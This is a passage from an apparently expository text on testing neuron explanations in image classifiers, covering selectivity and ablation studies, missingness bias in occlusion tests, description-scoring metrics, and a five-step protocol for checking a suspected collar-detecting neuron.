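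The autoencoder can't recover information the network has lost. A photograph with a collar and a maze also produces (1, 1), so the wheel unit would respond to it as well.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tries to measure how pure such units are in vision models without asking people about every one. It converts a unit's example images into numerical representations of their content, then scores how clear their common theme is ("clarity") and whether they contain several distinct themes ("polysemanticity"). User studies checked these scores against human perception.

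A simple score of this kind would be the average similarity between all pairs of example images. Suppose that neuron p's top 16 images are 8 collars and 8 wheels, and that two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same thing and 0.2 if they don't. Of the 120 pairs, 56 match and 64 don't, so the average is

(56 · 0.8 + 64 · 0.2) / 120 = 0.48

A unit that responded only to wheels would score 0.8.

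*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a monosemanticity score to networks trained on images and text. To validate the score, the study compared results from two image encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers, with people's preferences on 1,000 pairs of neurons. It reports that the score matched those preferences very well, which supports using it to compare learned units with the original neurons. But the study's record of each neuron includes its 16 most activating images. If people judge a neuron by images like these, their agreement with the score can't rule out other features at lower activations, where predictions failed in the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues.

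The choice of encoder also matters, because it determines which images count as similar. An encoder that represents objects would treat whiskers, spider webs and watermarks as unrelated, so a unit that responds to all three would get a low score, even if it responds to a single feature such as thin pale lines. Using two encoders reduces this risk but doesn't remove it if both represent objects.

Researchers working on language models often use a different procedure, described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). A language model writes a description of a sparse autoencoder unit from its activations, and a separate test measures how well the description predicts those activations. The average over many units serves as a score for the whole autoencoder. The paper reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among the learned units, so a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee a one-to-one match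 between units and features. These results may not carry over to image classifiers.

Better units also don't automatically have better relevance maps. Under the positive rule, the averaging that makes neurons' maps alike should also make learned units' maps alike, because their relevance passes through the same lower layers. An analyst might learn from a unit's example images, but not from its map, that it responds to collars.

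## Whether changing the feature or the neuron has the predicted effect

Example images rarely show a collar without a dog, so an analyst has to intervene to find out which one a neuron responds to. The analyst can paint out the collar to test whether the neuron responds to it, and can remove the neuron to test whether the network uses that neuron.

Removing a selective neuron may change little, as with the sentiment neuron, and a neuron that isn't selective for a feature may still be needed to detect it. Neuron p in the earlier example responds to both collars and wheels, so it isn't selective for either, but the next layer computes "collar" as ReLU(p − q) and can't detect collars without p.

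### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than unselective ones. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active on only one class and 0 for a unit whose mean activation is the same for every class. They then fixed one unit at a time at zero (a whole channel in convolutional networks) and measured how much the network's test error grew.

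In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others.

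The index measures preference for a class, not for a visual feature. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are furry animals (cats, deer, dogs and horses). A perfect fur detector with a mean activation of 1 on these classes and 0 on the other six would have a selectivity of (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not carry over to feature selectivity.

The measured effect of removing a neuron also depends on the outcome chosen. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed channels from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and measured the loss of accuracy in each class. The images that most strongly activated one channel showed beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.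 A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

With 365 classes, some class will show a large drop in accuracy by chance, so these figures need a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and erased one direction of the rotated layer at a time. This generally lowered the worst-affected class's accuracy less than erasing a real channel did. In another test, removing the ten channels that mattered most to a class lowered that class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing randomly chosen channels had a negligible effect.

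They also trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a channel was removed, based on the concepts that channel matched. On two other copies, it picked the right class out of 365 in 39% of cases. Selectivity also predicted the size of the largest class loss but remained a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy, so the two groups' findings are compatible.

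Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of channels in their VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered to a class on the training images, then removed channels and measured the effect on other images. For "ski resort", the four highest-ranked channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
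|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held on average across all the classes, which is strong evidence that the network relies mostly on a few channels to recognize each class. It is weaker evidence that the channels' labels are correct, because Bau and colleagues chose the channels by their effect on the class and labeled them by how well they matched annotated concepts. Confirming that the snow channel responds to snow would require editing the snow in the images.

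A generator is a network that turns random numbers into a picture, so the analyst can look for the feature directly in its output. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels that best matched trees from a generator of church scenes, and the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the parts that trees had hidden became visible. Turning on 20 "door" channels added doors to walls but almost never to the sky or to a tree, so a channel's effect depends on its surroundings in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study of generators, compared the channels that overlapped most with trees to channels chosen for their causal effect on trees, treating these as separate ways to pick units. A generator's neurons act before the picture exists, so these experiments can't show what a classifier's neurons detect.

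### Claims that can fail

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because its training assumed that every unit would be there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity)

A negative α discourages class selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Discouraging it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by over 2% on a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when selectivity fell nearly to zero. Encouraging selectivity, even slightly, reduced accuracy. Networks can therefore work without class-selective units. But training a network this way produces a different solution, so the result is consistent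 with the damage that Bau and colleagues measured in a normally trained network.

In a position paper, Leavitt and Morcos call for refutable hypotheses and give examples of inadequate ones. No experiment could refute the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function. The claim that removing such neurons lowers test accuracy is refutable, but it includes no alternative explanation.

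By this standard, "the map shows a collar neuron" is a poor hypothesis. A better one makes two predictions that could each prove false: painting out the collar will lower this neuron's activation more than its neighbours' activations, and more than painting out an equal-sized patch elsewhere on the dog would.

### What goes wrong when something is removed

Painting a collar out of an image means replacing it with something else, usually black. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this can badly distort a network's predictions. When they blacked out 16 × 16 patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It made similar mistakes whether they covered the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Once they had covered a quarter of an image, the network's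 predictions were largely unrelated to what was in it.

This can ruin a common test of explanations, in which researchers cover the regions that an explanation ranks highest and count how often the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ran the test on ResNet-50 with four sets of explanations: its own, those of a network with the same architecture trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. Covering the highest-ranked regions changed the predictions at roughly the same rate for all four.

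The bias has two remedies, but neither suits an analyst studying one neuron in a convolutional network. Jain and colleagues found that training with missing patches greatly reduced the bias, but a retrained network has different neurons. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so they can skip some, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid. Small edits, like the patches in the toyshop test, probably do less harm.

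The replacement can also contain the feature. If the supposed collar neuron responds to the edge of a dark band, a black patch on the dog's neck will keep it active. Replacing the collar with fur would remove the band, but it would also activate a fur neuron. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven replacements on a ResNet and reports that some are much less natural inputs for the network than others. The network assigned some replacements to a class with high confidence when they filled the whole image.

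Inpainting avoids the most unnatural images by using a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses it and ranks explanation methods differently, especially for convolutional networks. But *Back to the Baseline* points out that the inpainting model's influence is hard to separate from that of the network under study. For medical images, where no value is clearly neutral, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) repeats the test with several replacements. Despite these problems, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) cites a comparison on photographs of objects in which several methods beat a random baseline, even after a correction for the number of tests.

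Removing a neuron raises the same difficulty, because the next layer still receives a number in its place. In the example with p and q, a wheel produces (1, 1). Setting p to zero turns this into (0, 1), which is the code for a maze, so the network misses the wheel and detects a maze that isn't there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls such misleading input "spoofing". Holding p at 0.5 instead would make the next layer detect a collar at half strength in an empty image.

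The value used to replace a neuron's activation affects how much damage is measured. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing channels with their average activation was considerably more damaging than replacing them with zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes searching for the constant that harms performance least. Any remaining damage is then not due to a badly chosen constant, though even the best constant may slightly distort the network's later computation.

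A small effect is ambiguous too, since other neurons may carry the same information, and training can encourage this redundancy. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, switching off a random half of the channels in the last convolutional layer at each step. Removing any one of those channels afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most, while channels in the layer below became more important. An analyst who finds no effect from changing one neuron should therefore remove groups of similar neurons before concluding that the network ignores the feature.

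### Scoring a description

Even without editing anything, an analyst can test a description by using it to predict which photographs will activate the neuron. The result depends heavily on the score. Take a neuron that is active on 40 of 1,000 photographs, exactly those that show a collar, and three descriptions of it:

| | "Leather collar" | "Collar" | "Anything worn round the neck" |
|---|---|---|---|
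| Fits the description, neuron active | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Doesn't fit, neuron active | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits, neuron inactive | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Doesn't fit, neuron inactive | 960 | 960 | 920 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Intersection over union | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the activating photographs that fit the description, and precision is the share of the fitting photographs that activate the neuron. The overly broad description has perfect recall, and the overly narrow one has perfect precision. All three descriptions have high accuracy because most photographs have no collar and don't activate the neuron. Only intersection over union is clearly higher for the correct description than for the other two.

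*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, uses two sanity checks to test scores that measure how well a description matches a neuron. One check randomly deletes half of a correct description's labels, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. The study tested 18 scores on vision and language models, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when labels were added, and precision fell for only 46% of neurons when labels were removed.

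Passing is only a minimum requirement, so the study also used neurons with a known function, such as a classifier's output neurons. It checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, and recall reached 0.67.

These results weaken some of the evidence for neuron labels. Human raters who see only a neuron's top images are measuring recall, so they may accept a label that is too broad. Tests that generate pictures from a description are biased toward labels that are too narrow. Pictures of collars would reliably activate neuron p, so "collar" would score well even though p also responds to wheels. The high activation rates that Ji and colleagues reported for SIEVE warrant caution for the same reason.

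Newer work has the same problem. *LINE* (2026) scores its labels by how often a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, and by the average difference in activation. In the sanity checks, the first score fell for only 53% of neurons when labels were missing, and the second for only 60%. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) acknowledges that a high mean activation doesn't show specificity, and adds a comparison with unrelated images and a correlation score.

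A description also needs to be tested on images that weren't used to produce it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model is given 20 images that activate a neuron and then predicts which of 10 new images will also activate it. A description that fits only the images it was based on has failed in the same way as a classifier that has memorised its training data. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this parallel with machine learning explicit and derives formal guarantees from it.

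### A protocol for the collar neuron

If a relevance map highlights the dog's neck and an analyst suspects that a particular neuron detects collars, the analyst could test this in five steps, writing down the expected results first.

1. **Compare the maps.** Use the same rule to compute maps for, say, 50 other active neurons at the same position in the layer. If the suspect's map resembles theirs as closely as they resemble one another, it is not evidence about this neuron in particular.
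2. **Edit the region.** Replace the collar with fur, then repeat with a different replacement. Record the activations of all 51 neurons.
3. **Edit the feature elsewhere.** Add a collar to a dog without one and to a table leg, and swap the original for a dark ribbon. Place each new collar near the centre of the neuron's receptive field.
4. **Predict new photographs.** Draw them from the whole range of activations, include collars without dogs and dogs without collars, and use a score that penalises both broad and narrow descriptions.
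5. **Run random controls.** Replace patches of the same size at random places on the dog, and score randomly chosen descriptions on the new photographs. If the analyst screens all 512 neurons at a position with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 26 will pass by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter.

The second and fifth steps combine into one number. Write D for the percentage by which an edit lowers a neuron's activation:

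effect = (D_collar − D_random) for the suspect − average of (D_collar − D_random) for the others

If editing the collar lowers the suspected neuron's activation by 80% and editing a random patch lowers it by 10%, the difference is 70 percentage points. If the same edits lower the other neurons' activations by 30% and 10% on average, their difference is 20 points. Subtracting 20 from 70 leaves 50 points that general damage to the image and a shared dependence on the neck don't explain.

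A claim that the classifier relies on collars needs a further experiment. The analyst has to remove the neuron, both alone and together with others that pass the same tests, and compare the effect on every class with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.
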